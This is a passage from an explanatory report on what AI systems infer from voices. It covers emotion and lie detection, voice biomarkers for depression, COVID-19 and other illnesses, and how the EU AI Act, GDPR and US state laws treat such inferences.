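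Feng and colleagues suggest training an emotion recogniser to predict the speaker's sex or age as well, because emotional expression can differ between groups. This could make the emotion labels more accurate, but the system would then also infer sex or age, which are sensitive too, from every caller's voice.

### Lie detection in an Oklahoma jail

Emotion researchers can rarely check a label against an outside fact, but lie detection researchers sometimes can. Police departments have spent millions of dollars on voice stress analysis, software that vendors say can detect lies from changes in the voice. Damphousse (2008), in *Voice Stress Analysis*, tested two such programs on 319 recent arrestees in the Oklahoma County jail, who answered questions about recent drug use. Urine tests then showed who had told the truth.

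The programs flagged 15% of the people who falsely denied using drugs and 8.5% of those who told the truth. Damphousse put the overall accuracy at about 50%, and the National Institute of Justice, which funded the study, compared it to flipping a coin.

The software was nearly twice as likely to flag a liar as an honest person, so its flags carry a little information. But if one suspect in five were lying, at these rates only about 31% of the flagged suspects would be liars, and the software would miss 85% of the lies.

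Detecting lies from a voice relies on the weak assumption that lying produces stress and that stress produces a detectable sound. An honest person who has just been arrested has many reasons to be stressed, and a practised liar may be calm. Similarly, sounding tense doesn't mean a person is angry, and there is no equivalent of a urine test to check whether they are.

These programs are old, and modern speech encoders pick up far more detail, so the result doesn't rule out better future systems. It does show that a product can spread through police departments before anyone has checked its output against the facts. The study also found that people may lie less when they believe the machine works, a possible benefit that doesn't depend on the machine being accurate.

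### Responding to tone without reporting a feeling

A voice assistant needs some sensitivity to tone to hold a conversation. "You're coming" is a statement or a question depending on the pitch at the end. "Great, another update" is usually a complaint. A caller who whispers probably wants a quiet answer, and one who speaks haltingly may need more time before the assistant speaks. For all of this, the assistant only needs to know how the words would sound to an ordinary listener, which it can learn from raters' labels. It doesn't need to make a claim about what the caller feels.

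Models can often choose a suitable response without being good at naming emotions. *EmoS* (2026) tests the two abilities separately. Qwen3-Omni averaged about 41% on the two tests of perceiving emotion and 62% on the four tests of managing it, while people scored 83% and 88%. Random guessing would score around 25% to 27% on both kinds of test. The content of a conversation may make the right response fairly easy to choose, even for a model that can't name the tone.

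Responding to a guessed emotion is usually less risky than reporting it, mainly because the caller can notice the response and correct it. If a model slows down and softens its voice for a caller who was only tired, the caller may be puzzled or mildly annoyed, and can say, "I'm fine, just tell me the balance." If the model writes "customer hostile" in a file, the next agent reads the label without having heard the call, and the caller never gets a chance to dispute it.

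The distinction between naming an emotion and reacting to tone fails when a reaction has consequences outside the conversation. A phone system that moves angry-sounding customers to the back of the queue makes a decision based on emotion without reporting that emotion to anyone. So does a system that offers discounts only to people who sound ready to cancel. This may be worse for callers than an explicit label, because they have no label to ask for or dispute. A rule that only stops models from naming emotions would miss these cases, but banning every reaction to tone would also ban ordinary courtesy.

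To find out whether a speaker's tone affects a model's decisions, a developer has to vary the tone and compare the decisions, as with accents. Asking the model whether it noticed the tone is not enough. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, MiMo-V2.6-Flash answered 7.7 percentage points more of the questions correctly when the voice was frustrated, although it almost never labelled that voice as frustrated. It may have been reacting to something incidental, such as clearer or faster speech. The other seven models showed no detectable change.

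When a user does ask about emotion, the model can limit its answer to what the evidence supports. Suppose the caller who is running late speaks fast and a little loudly. The model could say that he sounds rushed, that some listeners might hear irritation, and that being late would explain both. This describes perceived emotion, and a friend who knows him can use it to judge what he feels. A model with only the recording has no good basis for saying "He is angry with you," because that is a claim about his feelings.

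## Inferring illness

Hoarseness alone is weak evidence of its cause, but diseases do change speech, sometimes too subtly for a listener to notice. Companies have been trying for years to develop medical tests based on these changes.

According to *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, a review of the ethics and law of voice-based health tests, speech depends on more than 100 muscles as well as on breathing and thinking. It can therefore go wrong at many points.

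Parkinson's disease affects speech fairly directly. It makes movements of the chest, larynx and tongue smaller and slower, which makes many patients' speech quiet and monotonous. *Listening to the Mind*, a review of research on vocal biomarkers, cites several studies that detected Parkinson's accurately from speech, but reports that results in this field often generalise poorly because of small samples or differences in language, age and sex. Distinguishing diagnosed patients from healthy volunteers is also easier than what a doctor has to do, which is to tell early Parkinson's from the other reasons a 70-year-old might speak softly.

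People in a depressive episode tend to speak slowly, hesitate and leave long pauses. So do people who are grieving, sedated or short of sleep, which makes these signs harder to interpret. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) says most earlier studies were small and took place in highly controlled settings. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* (Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues, 2026) adds that few studies have followed the same patients over time or included people who don't speak English.

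Cognitive decline affects what people say and how long they take to find a word, so much of the evidence is in the language and not the voice. The German company ki:elements tests for it by phone. An AI voice agent gives the person a ten-minute task, and software measures 70 features of the speech. According to HospiMedica's *Automated Phone Speech Test Identifies Alzheimer’s Pathology for Prescreening*, researchers tried it on 736 people in Spain, the UK, Germany and Sweden. It distinguished unimpaired people from those with mild impairment or early dementia, and it gave information about markers of disease in their spinal fluid. The participants came from five separate groups, which makes this better evidence than a study at a single clinic. But the result depends on the task, and leaving a ten-second voicemail doesn't test the caller's memory.

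A respiratory infection can swell the vocal folds, block the nose (which changes the sounds "m" and "n") and cause coughing. Anyone can hear that a speaker has a heavy cold, but it is difficult to tell which infection is causing it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research teams believed that software could do this.

### How developers make a voice biomarker

A voice biomarker, or vocal biomarker, is a measurable feature of speech proposed as a sign of a disease. The editorial *Listening for congestion in heart failure* notes that the field hasn't settled on an exact definition. Methods of recording and analysis also vary. Kintsugi, a company in California, developed software that uses voice biomarkers to detect depression. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*. Three of the five authors worked for the company.

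1. **Recruitment.** The team advertised on social media in the US and Canada and paid participants five dollars. Of 85,530 people who enrolled, 64,058 didn't meet the criteria and 6,574 sent unusable audio, which left 14,898.
2. **A reference answer.** Each participant filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with nine questions about symptoms of depression and a maximum score of 27. A score of 10 or more counted as moderate to severe depression.
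3. **A recording task.** Participants answered the question "How was your day?" in English for at least 25 seconds, using their own phones or computers.
4. **Features and a model.** Developers can choose the features themselves, such as the length of pauses or small variations in loudness, or let a neural network find its own. The team trained its model on 10,442 of the participants.
5. **A test on new people.** The team compared the model's verdicts with the questionnaire scores of the other 4,456.
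6. **A clinical trial.** Kintsugi planned a further study of 1,000 people, starting in March 2025, according to BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*. This one would compare the software with a structured interview by a clinician, which is a better reference than a questionnaire.

The people in step 5 were new to the model, but they had answered the same advertisements as the people in step 4. A model can learn a quirk of the recruitment and still pass such a test, because both groups share it.

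### A COVID-19 detector that mostly detected symptoms

The pandemic provided the best-documented example of this failure. In *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (2020), Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana proposed that a forced cough into a phone could reveal the infection even in people without symptoms. They collected recordings from 5,320 people through a website. By July 2022, 93 published papers had reported evidence that COVID-19 could be detected from sound, and 44 of them reported scores above 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

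*Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) reports a study for the UK government that recorded 67,842 adults. All had results from a PCR test, the standard laboratory test for COVID-19, and 23,514 were infected. Each person read out "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", breathed out sharply three times, and coughed.

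Coppock and colleagues measured performance with the area under the curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen infected person gets a higher score from the software than a randomly chosen uninfected person:

AUC = P(S₊ > S₋)

where S₊ is the infected person's score and S₋ the uninfected person's. Guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers split their participants at random into a training group and a test group, as earlier teams had done, the best model reached an AUC of 0.846 from the spoken sentence.

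Most of that came from how people entered the study. Many participants came from the national testing service, where people usually took a test because they had symptoms. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population, and a larger share of them were uninfected. Infection and symptoms were therefore much more strongly correlated among the participants (0.66) than they would be in a general population with 2% infected (0.15).

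A difference in symptoms between infected and uninfected participants can inflate a study's accuracy score. Suppose a study has 1,000 infected people, 900 of whom cough, and 1,000 uninfected people, 200 of whom cough. Software that detects only coughing would correctly classify 900 infected and 800 uninfected people, or 85% of the total. In a winter when ordinary colds made half of uninfected people cough, the same software would wrongly flag that half as infected.

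This is confounding, where something other than the disease differs between the groups and the model learns that difference instead. To remove it, Coppock and colleagues built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each for every combination of age band, gender, recruitment route and symptoms. A cough no longer helped the model tell the groups apart, because it was equally common in both, and the AUC fell to 0.619.

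Even the 0.619 may not reflect the virus. When the researchers tried to remove the effects of unmeasured differences, such as the recording environment or unreported symptoms, performance fell nearly to chance. They consider these tests inconclusive.

COVID-19 causes coughs, so a detector that responds to coughs is responding partly to the disease, and matching may therefore be too strict. However, people already know whether they are coughing and can report it in a questionnaire for free. Coppock and colleagues therefore also compared the audio model with one that used only symptoms and basic facts such as age and smoking. They used a test set that imitated the general population, where 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms.

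| What the model used | Test group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Random split of participants | 0.846 |
| Audio | Matched on symptoms, age, gender and recruitment route | 0.619 |
| Audio | Imitation of general population | 0.733 |
| Symptoms and basic facts | Imitation of general population | 0.757 |
| Both together | Imitation of general population | 0.787 |

The questionnaire did slightly better than the recording. Using both gave a small improvement over either alone, so the paper's title slightly overstates this result. Whether that improvement had any practical value depended on how common the infection was and how much harm a false alarm did. In recordings collected by another team, the gap was wider, with the questionnaire scoring 0.79 and the audio 0.68.

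For an audio language model, this comparison matters more than the fall in the AUC, because the model can ask someone who may be ill about their symptoms. For COVID-19, the answers were more informative than the sound of the voice.

### What researchers have done since

Coppock and colleagues recommend recording participants' symptoms and how they joined the study, and reporting what the audio adds to existing methods. Later work has followed some of this advice, but confounding remains a problem. *Voice biomarkers*, from the German government's innovation agency SPRIND, lists things that interfere outside the laboratory, including other illnesses, medication, microphones, dialects, background noise and patients' good and bad days.

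One response is to compare patients with themselves. Noah Labs, a company developing a test for worsening heart failure, is following 123 patients who were hospitalised with the condition, according to Tundra Space's *Pre-Symptomatic Detection of Impending Decompensation in Heart Failure Through Voice Data*. They record themselves daily for six months, and the software compares each recording with one made when the patient left hospital. A Dutch accent or the effects of 40 years of smoking are present in both recordings, so the software can't mistake them for a change in the heart, but it could still mistake a head cold or a new phone for one. Daily testing also produces more false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of recordings, the average patient would get nearly two in six months.

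Researchers are also trying to standardise the recordings. *Master protocols in vocal biomarker development to reduce variability* argues for shared protocols, so that differences between studies are less likely to come from the microphone or the task. *Bridging AI innovation and healthcare* expresses hope that voice biomarkers could work regardless of language or geography. That seems more plausible for a tremor in the vocal folds than for pauses, which vary with the language and the speaker's fluency in it.

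Bridge2AI-Voice, a dataset funded by the US National Institutes of Health, links voices to clinical information. It started with 306 participants, according to PhysioNet's *New Dataset* (2025). Bridge2AI reports that version 4.0.0 has 48,226 recordings from 1,370 people at five sites in the US and Canada. That is about eight minutes of audio per person. The participants have voice, neurological, mood or respiratory disorders.

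A link to clinical information should make it easier to check whether a model is detecting the disease or something that accompanies it. But the sites chose people because they had conditions known to affect the voice, so researchers can't use the dataset to estimate how well a test would work in the general public. The dataset is also small. Coppock and colleagues started with nearly 68,000 people, and strict matching left 1,814 in the test set. Matching this dataset's 1,370 people, who have many different disorders, in the same way would leave very few for any one disease.

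The project publishes measurements derived from its voice recordings but restricts access to the recordings themselves. Researchers who want the audio have to apply to an access committee and get their institution's approval, according to PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Adult Cohort is via Synapse* (2026).

### Screening for depression

Kintsugi's model gave each recording a score from 0 to 1. It reported signs of depression for scores above 0.5631 and no signs for scores below 0.4449. It gave no result for the 920 people in between, about 20% of the test group, and recommended further evaluation.

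Among people who got a verdict, sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5%. Both figures look better because they leave out the doubtful cases. Of everyone tested, about 58% got a verdict that agreed with the questionnaire. Declining to answer is still a sensible feature in a medical test, because a clinician can follow up the uncertain cases.

Just over 45% of the participants scored above 10 on the questionnaire, probably because people with depression were more interested in a study about it. Mazur and colleagues put the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the US at 8.6%. With that base rate, the positive predictive value is

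(0.713 × 0.086) / (0.713 × 0.086 + 0.265 × 0.914) ≈ 0.20

The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people at each prevalence.

| | 45% have depression | 8.6% have depression |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 321 | 61 |
| Wrongly flagged | 146 | 242 |
| Missed | 129 | 25 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 20% |

In the general population, four out of five people flagged as depressed would not have depression. A negative result would be right about 96% of the time, but 91.4% of people don't have depression anyway.

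The nine-item questionnaire is also imperfect. Mazur and colleagues give it a sensitivity and specificity of 88%, so if 8.6% of people have depression, about 41% of those it flags would have it. That is twice the software's figure. If the software's errors were unrelated to the questionnaire's, only about 16% of the people the software flagged would have depression by a clinician's standard. The best argument for the software is that it might reach people who would never get the questionnaire. Mazur and colleagues cite estimates that doctors screen for depression in fewer than 4% of primary care visits.

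The results also differed by gender. The software caught 74.0% of the women with high questionnaire scores but only 59.3% of the men. Among people without high scores, it correctly cleared 68.9% of the women and 83.9% of the men. The two rates add up to almost the same total for each gender, which suggests that the software distinguished depressed from non-depressed people about equally well in both groups but gave men lower scores overall. Mazur and colleagues say one possible reason is that depression is less common among men, so a model may learn to treat a deep voice as a sign of good mental health. Separate thresholds for men and women could even out the errors, but using them would require knowing each speaker's gender.

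The Annals of Family Medicine published the study with discussion questions for readers. One is about spectrum bias, a test's tendency to look better when the study has many clear-cut cases and few borderline ones. Another is why testing on part of the original sample differs from testing on a completely different population.

### What happened to Kintsugi, and what regulators have cleared

In the US, a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software for detecting a disease. If the software resembles a device already on the market, the company can apply for 510(k) clearance. A new type of device usually goes through a longer process called De Novo.

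Kintsugi spent four years discussing a De Novo application with the FDA. In slides titled *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, its founder, Grace Chang, complained to an FDA advisory committee that the process was too slow. By then the company expected its software to return no result in 35% of cases. Chang argued that the software would still be a huge improvement on current screening.

Kintsugi then ran out of money. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang announced that the company was closing its commercial operations and releasing its work for anyone to use. The FDA had not cleared the product, though the announcement's phrase "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance" could suggest that it had. Innolitics, a consultancy that advises such companies, reports in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work and never filed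 the application, although Chang's slides refer to a "submission".

A depression detector that never got clearance is now free to download. A clinic in a country with few psychiatrists could use it, and so could an employer with recordings of job interviews. Innolitics adds that Kintsugi could have avoided the FDA by calling its product a "general wellness" tool, as many companies do, and that keeping a useful test off the market also harms patients. The second point is fair, but the size of that harm depends on how well the test works in ordinary clinics, and the evidence that would have shown this is missing.

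As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have cleared any test that detects a disease from speech. Announcements in this field can easily suggest otherwise:

- **Heart failure.** Noah Labs (2026) announced in March that the FDA had given its voice test breakthrough designation. That speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't permit sales. Medical Device Network reported that the company expected EU approval by the middle of the year.
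- **Parkinson's disease.** The FDA cleared a phone app from Neu Health in 2025, as reported in Practical Neurology's *Smartphone-Based Tremor Monitoring System For People with Parkinson’s Cleared by FDA* (2025). The company's wider platform also records speech, but the clearance is for measuring tremor.
- **Dementia.** Canary Speech (2026) offers a voice model to support clinical decisions about Alzheimer's disease. Under "regulatory status" it lists certifications for privacy, security and management systems, none of which concerns medical accuracy.

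Medical products need a CE mark to show that they meet the legal requirements for sale in the EU. Some voice products have had one. EIT Digital's *∆elta gains CE certification to officially accelerate commercialisation* announced a mark for a ki:elements app that tests for cognitive decline. C-mo Medical Solutions has one for a device that counts coughs and measures their intensity without recording conversations, a more modest task than diagnosis.

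A CE mark does not prove that a test can do what it claims. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Vocalis Identifies Vocal COVID-19 Biomarker; Announces Clinical Results And CE Mark* reported on a CE-marked app meant to detect COVID-19 from the voice, an approach that did poorly in the British study. Under the EU's older rules, makers of low-risk devices could often certify their own products. The current rules require an outside body to assess more kinds of software.

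### A medical test and a guess in a chat

Someone who takes the ki:elements test knows it is a test. The developer has chosen the task and measured the errors, and a doctor can follow up the result. When a user asks an audio language model "Does she sound ill?", the model has only whatever recording it gets and no fixed threshold, and its answer may change with the wording of the question. General models have also done poorly in the little testing there is. The models Wang and colleagues tested averaged about 42% on speakers' health, and none reached 50%.

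However, patients don't always know that medical software is analyzing their voice. Chang's slides describe Kintsugi's tool as running in the background of a medical call, "frictionless, language-agnostic, and invisible to the patient", although the published study used only English. A patient who doesn't know about the test can't refuse it or mention that they slept badly.

Some companies want to detect illness outside medical calls too. Speechmatics' *AI can now understand health signals from 15 seconds of your voice* (2026) advertises a service, built with the company thymia, that looks for more than 30 signals in ordinary conversation, including depression symptoms and type 2 diabetes. Small error rates add up over many checks, as they do in a search through thousands of voiceprints. If 30 independent checks each had a specificity of 95%, a person with none of the conditions would have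 about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of getting at least one flag.

Whether a doubtful flag is worth acting on depends on what happens next. Coppock and colleagues give a formula for this. If a missed case costs nothing extra, it reduces to

expected benefit per person = p × sensitivity × B − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × C

where p is the share of people with the condition, B the net benefit of a correct alarm and C the cost of a false one. Take a test with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity and a disease that affects 2% of people. Among 1,000 people it raises 14 correct alarms and 294 false ones, so it does more good than harm only if a correct alarm is worth over 21 times the cost of a false one.

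An emergency call could meet that condition. If a caller is gasping and the software suggests a cardiac problem, the dispatcher can ask another question, which takes a few seconds and might save a life. Sending an ambulance on every alarm would be harder to justify, because an ambulance at a false alarm isn't available to anyone else. Hospitals have begun to try something similar where staff are already watching the patient. *Translating AI research into reality*, a summary of a 2025 conference on voice AI, describes a pilot by the physician Hugo Botha's team that uses speech analysis to flag early signs of complications after surgery. Patients benefit only if the flags lead to earlier treatment, which the existence of a pilot doesn't show.

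An employer who screens applicants with the same test gets the same 294 false alarms, and the applicants bear the cost.

A chatbot can usually help in an emergency without diagnosing anyone. If a user is struggling for breath while asking about the weather, the model should mention the breathing, ask whether the user is all right and tell them how to get help. A rule against inferring illness would be dangerous if it prevented this. With a less urgent symptom such as hoarseness, the model can mention it and ask how long it has lasted, since a doctor should examine hoarseness that persists for weeks, whatever the cause.

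With the voicemail, the model can't ask the caller anything, but the friend who received the message can call back and ask.

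## What the law bans, permits and requires

A friend, a manager and a doctor who ask a model the same question about a voice can have very different legal duties. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has the most detailed rules. It puts some duties on providers, who develop and supply AI systems, and others on deployers, the organisations that use them. Its bans took effect on February 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, deployers using emotion recognition have had to tell the people they use it on. The EU has postponed stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, which include any emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban, until December 2, 2027.

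The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) discuss many borderline cases. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### What counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission counts voice among these characteristics. It did so again in its 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

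Because the definition includes the word "intentions", it covers more than emotions. A phone system that offers discounts to callers who sound ready to cancel probably qualifies, even if it never labels anyone as angry, because it infers an intention from their voices.

Inferring emotion from written text doesn't meet the definition, because text isn't biometric data. A cascaded system, which gives the language model only a transcript, is therefore probably not covered, but an end-to-end system that infers the same emotion from the sound is. However, the European Commission's example of text is an article, not a transcript of speech, and a transcript in which the speech recogniser had added "[shouting]" would still carry information from the voice. The distinction is also hard to check. Luo, Lu and Salam found that audio models often infer frustration from the words even when told to judge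 only the tone, so an employer couldn't easily show whether the words or the tone had led a model to call someone frustrated.

The Commission distinguishes observing a voice from inferring an emotion. Software may detect that someone is whispering or has raised their voice, but concluding that they are angry is emotion recognition, even if it is called an "angry attitude". The law firm Hogan Lovells finds the same warning in the draft high-risk guidelines. A hedged answer such as "He sounds irritated, though he may just be late" is more honest than "He is angry", but it seems to count too, because it still infers an emotion from a voice.

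The Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, so software that detects tiredness in a pilot's voice isn't recognising emotion. The Commission adds that identifying whether a person is sick isn't emotion recognition either, but says that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work would remain prohibited. Depression is an illness, so the two statements are hard to reconcile unless the Commission thinks that detecting depression, unlike detecting a cold, involves inferring feelings. On that reading, an employer could check voices for colds without breaking the emotion ban, though data protection law would probably prevent it.

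### Call centres, classrooms and dangerous chemicals

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission interprets the workplace ban to cover contractors, volunteers and job applicants.

A call centre may use voice recognition to track its customers' anger, for instance to help employees cope with angry callers, but not to track its employees' anger. Both voices are on the same call, so the software has to tell them apart and ignore the employee's. If it attributes a customer's outburst to the employee, it does what the ban is meant to prevent. The Commission accepts that a system aimed at other people can't always avoid picking up workers, such as security staff in a stadium crowd.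 It still expects deployers to take precautions, a point that Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* also makes.

The European Commission treats software that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls as prohibited, even if its purpose is to prevent conflict. The ban can also cover software whose main purpose isn't to detect emotion. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* discusses a system meant for transcribing meetings that can also infer emotions, which fairly describes many audio language models. Employees may use emotion recognition for practice, however, if the results don't reach human resources or affect their jobs.

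In education, an app that reads emotions can be legal or illegal depending on who chose it. An adult may use one to learn Spanish at home, but a school may not require its students to use the same app. A drama school may use such software in role play if the results don't affect anyone's grade.

The exceptions are narrow:

- **Medical reasons.** Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark. General monitoring of stress or well-being doesn't count.
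- **Safety reasons.** These cover life and health, not theft or fraud. An employer could measure the stress of someone handling dangerous chemicals but couldn't use the result to assess their work.

The Commission also lists helping autistic employees as a medical reason, and mentions systems that help people understand their colleagues' emotions. An autistic employee might therefore be allowed to ask an AI model whether a colleague is upset, even though their manager is not allowed to. It is unclear whether an ordinary chatbot would qualify, since it has no CE mark.

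### Race, accent and identity

A separate ban covers systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer race, religion, philosophical beliefs, politics, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It applies in every setting, not only at work and in education. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that purports to work out a speaker's race by listening to them. The example includes systems that only claim the ability, so a seller can't escape the ban by admitting that the product doesn't work.

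The ban doesn't list accent, nationality, gender, age or health, so it allows software that labels accents. But a business that used those labels to infer race would be making a banned inference indirectly. The German migration office's dialect software suggests a country of origin, which is not the same as race, so the ban doesn't clearly apply to it. Some inferences outside the ban are still high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that the draft guidelines classify sorting people by ethnic origin or health data as high-risk, but not sorting them by age or gender for advertising.

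The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a developer can label recordings by race to check that a model treats speakers equally.

The Act does much less to restrict identifying speakers. It bans the police from using live remote biometric identification, including by voice, in public spaces, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. That ban doesn't cover checking that a caller is the customer they claim to be. The Act also bans indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet for recognition databases, but the Commission confirms that this ban doesn't extend to voice samples. Someone could build a database of voices from online videos without breaking this rule, although data protection law would still apply.

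The Act defines biometric identification as comparing someone's biometric data with data stored in a database. That definition does not clearly cover a model that recognises a politician from what it learned in training. GPT-4o recognised Donald Trump without a separate database, and it is unsettled whether a network's internal numbers count as one.

### Telling people that software is judging their voice

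Deployers must inform everyone exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, no later than the first exposure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to recordings as well as live use, and to sorting by age or gender even where that isn't high-risk. The police don't have to inform people if the law permits them to use such a system to investigate crime.

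The Commission's examples of notice are a pop-up before a computer game and a sign at the entrance to an exhibition. Both involve faces, and in both the person is there to read the notice. A company that answers the phone can play an announcement first. But if it decides to run last year's voicemails through an emotion recogniser, the callers are no longer on the line to hear one. The Commission allows notice in advance, so a notice in the voicemail greeting would have worked, but only if the company had already planned the analysis when the callers left their messages.

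The Act doesn't require the notice to explain why the company wants to know people's emotions. Data protection law does.

Providers of voice assistants must also design them so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. The European Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start of a call, and considers a tone or a line in the terms and conditions insufficient. It recommends reminders where users may be in distress. But a caller who hears "This is an AI-powered assistant" still doesn't know that the assistant is also assessing their mood. The business that uses the assistant has to disclose that in a second notice.

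An assistant that only softens its voice for a frustrated caller may need that second notice, depending on its purpose. If it is meant to respond to emotion, the definition seems to apply even though the assistant never names the emotion. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A provider that advertises empathy for frustrated users will find it harder to argue that its assistant infers frustration by accident.

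The legal duties began in August, but the guidelines took longer. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated July 20, made the guidelines applicable only once the Commission had formally adopted them in all languages. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), updated on November 5, now describes them as adopted.

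The AI Act's high-risk rules will require providers to manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Final guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are due by the end of 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*. Until December 2027, a call centre that sorts customers by anger must tell them so, but the Act sets no standard for how accurate the software must be. This is a considerable gap because emotion recognisers perform poorly on natural speech.

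### When a recording becomes biometric or health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. Under the GDPR, the processing must produce data that allows or confirms a person's unique identification, and the European Commission notes that the AI Act omits this condition. The GDPR gives its strictest protection to biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, and to data about health, ethnic origin, religion and some other subjects. Anyone handling such data needs explicit consent or one of a few other grounds, such as medical diagnosis.

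The voicemail can therefore change its legal status without anyone altering the recording:

- **Storing it.** The recording is personal data if someone can work out who the caller is. It isn't yet biometric data.
- **Matching the voice.** If a bank turns the message into a voiceprint to check that Dana left it, the voiceprint is biometric data under the strict rules.
- **Judging the mood.** Software that infers anger without identifying the caller uses biometric data under the AI Act but not necessarily under the GDPR.
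- **Looking for illness.** "I've got the flu" is health data as soon as someone records it about an identifiable person. A hoarse voice alone generally isn't, or nearly every recording would be, but a conclusion that the caller is ill is.

In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that the strict rules on sensitive information apply even if the information is wrong. If a voice test wrongly flags someone as depressed, the result is therefore still health data about that person.

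The strict rules also complicate the design of an assistant that keeps flatmates' information private from each other. If it stores a voiceprint for each flatmate, the company behind it probably needs their explicit consent. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but that exemption covers the flatmates, not the company. A guest who speaks near the device hasn't given the company consent.

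The GDPR can also prohibit something the AI Act allows. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to detect emotions in recorded customer calls. The bank used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back, and hadn't properly told callers about the analysis. The AI Act allows such tracking, but that wouldn't have helped the bank, because a company has to comply with both laws.

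### Illinois and Texas protect voiceprints

The United States has no national equivalent of these laws, but Illinois has had a strict biometrics law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, since 2008. Before a company collects someone's voiceprint, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be electronic. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, a company that repeatedly takes the same person's voiceprint in the same way owes damages only once.

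The law lists "voiceprint" as a biometric identifier but doesn't define it. A plain recording isn't one, so many disputes depend on what the software does with the sound. A customer sued McDonald's over a voice assistant that took orders at a drive-through, alleging that it analysed features such as pitch and could infer age, accent and national origin. In 2022 a federal judge let the case proceed, finding it reasonable to infer from the complaint that the software had collected a voiceprint, though this was far from proven. Audio language models raise the same question of whether software collects a voiceprint, because their encoders keep information about the speaker even if the developer only wants the words.

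The law exempts financial institutions covered by federal privacy rules, so Dana's bank could take her voiceprint without a written release. It also exempts state and local governments and contractors working for them, which probably includes a company that monitors calls for a state prison. Information captured from a patient in a health care setting is exempt too.

Texas also requires notice and consent before a business captures a voiceprint for a commercial purpose. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Since January 2026 the law has exempted biometric data used to develop or offer AI models, unless someone uses or deploys the system to identify a specific individual. This gives developers a legal reason to train a model not to name speakers. A developer whose model answers "Who is this?" is much closer to losing the exemption than one whose model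 refuses, even if both models were trained on the same recordings.

### California bans emotion inference at work

California has gone further on emotion with AB 1883. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Barnes & Thornburg, *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*).

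Under AB 1883 as signed, an employer may not use a workplace surveillance tool with AI on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect data from their nervous systems. An older version would also have barred employers from inferring religious beliefs, disability and ancestry, but the signed law doesn't. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), a bill-tracking page, reproduces the final wording under a summary of the older version.

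AB 1883 covers more kinds of data than the EU's ban. Its definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' communications or behaviour, other than a person watching directly. Software that infers an employee's mood from emails would therefore break California's rule but not the EU's, which covers only inferences from biometric data. Similarly, a voice system that switched from sound to transcripts might avoid the EU's ban but would still fall under California's.

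It is narrower in other respects. It protects "a person employed by an employer", which seems to leave out job applicants. It exempts some aviation and defence work where federal rules or contracts reasonably require the tool. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, though Barnes & Thornburg point out that penalties could add up if the state counts each employee or each use separately.

The clause on safety is ambiguous. The law lets employers use a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" it doesn't fit the description in the ban. This could allow employers to infer emotions for safety reasons. Barnes & Thornburg read it more narrowly, as allowing safety tools only if they don't infer emotions at all. A haulage company that wants to detect panic in its drivers' voices would need to know which reading is right.

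### "Is this person upset?" in four settings

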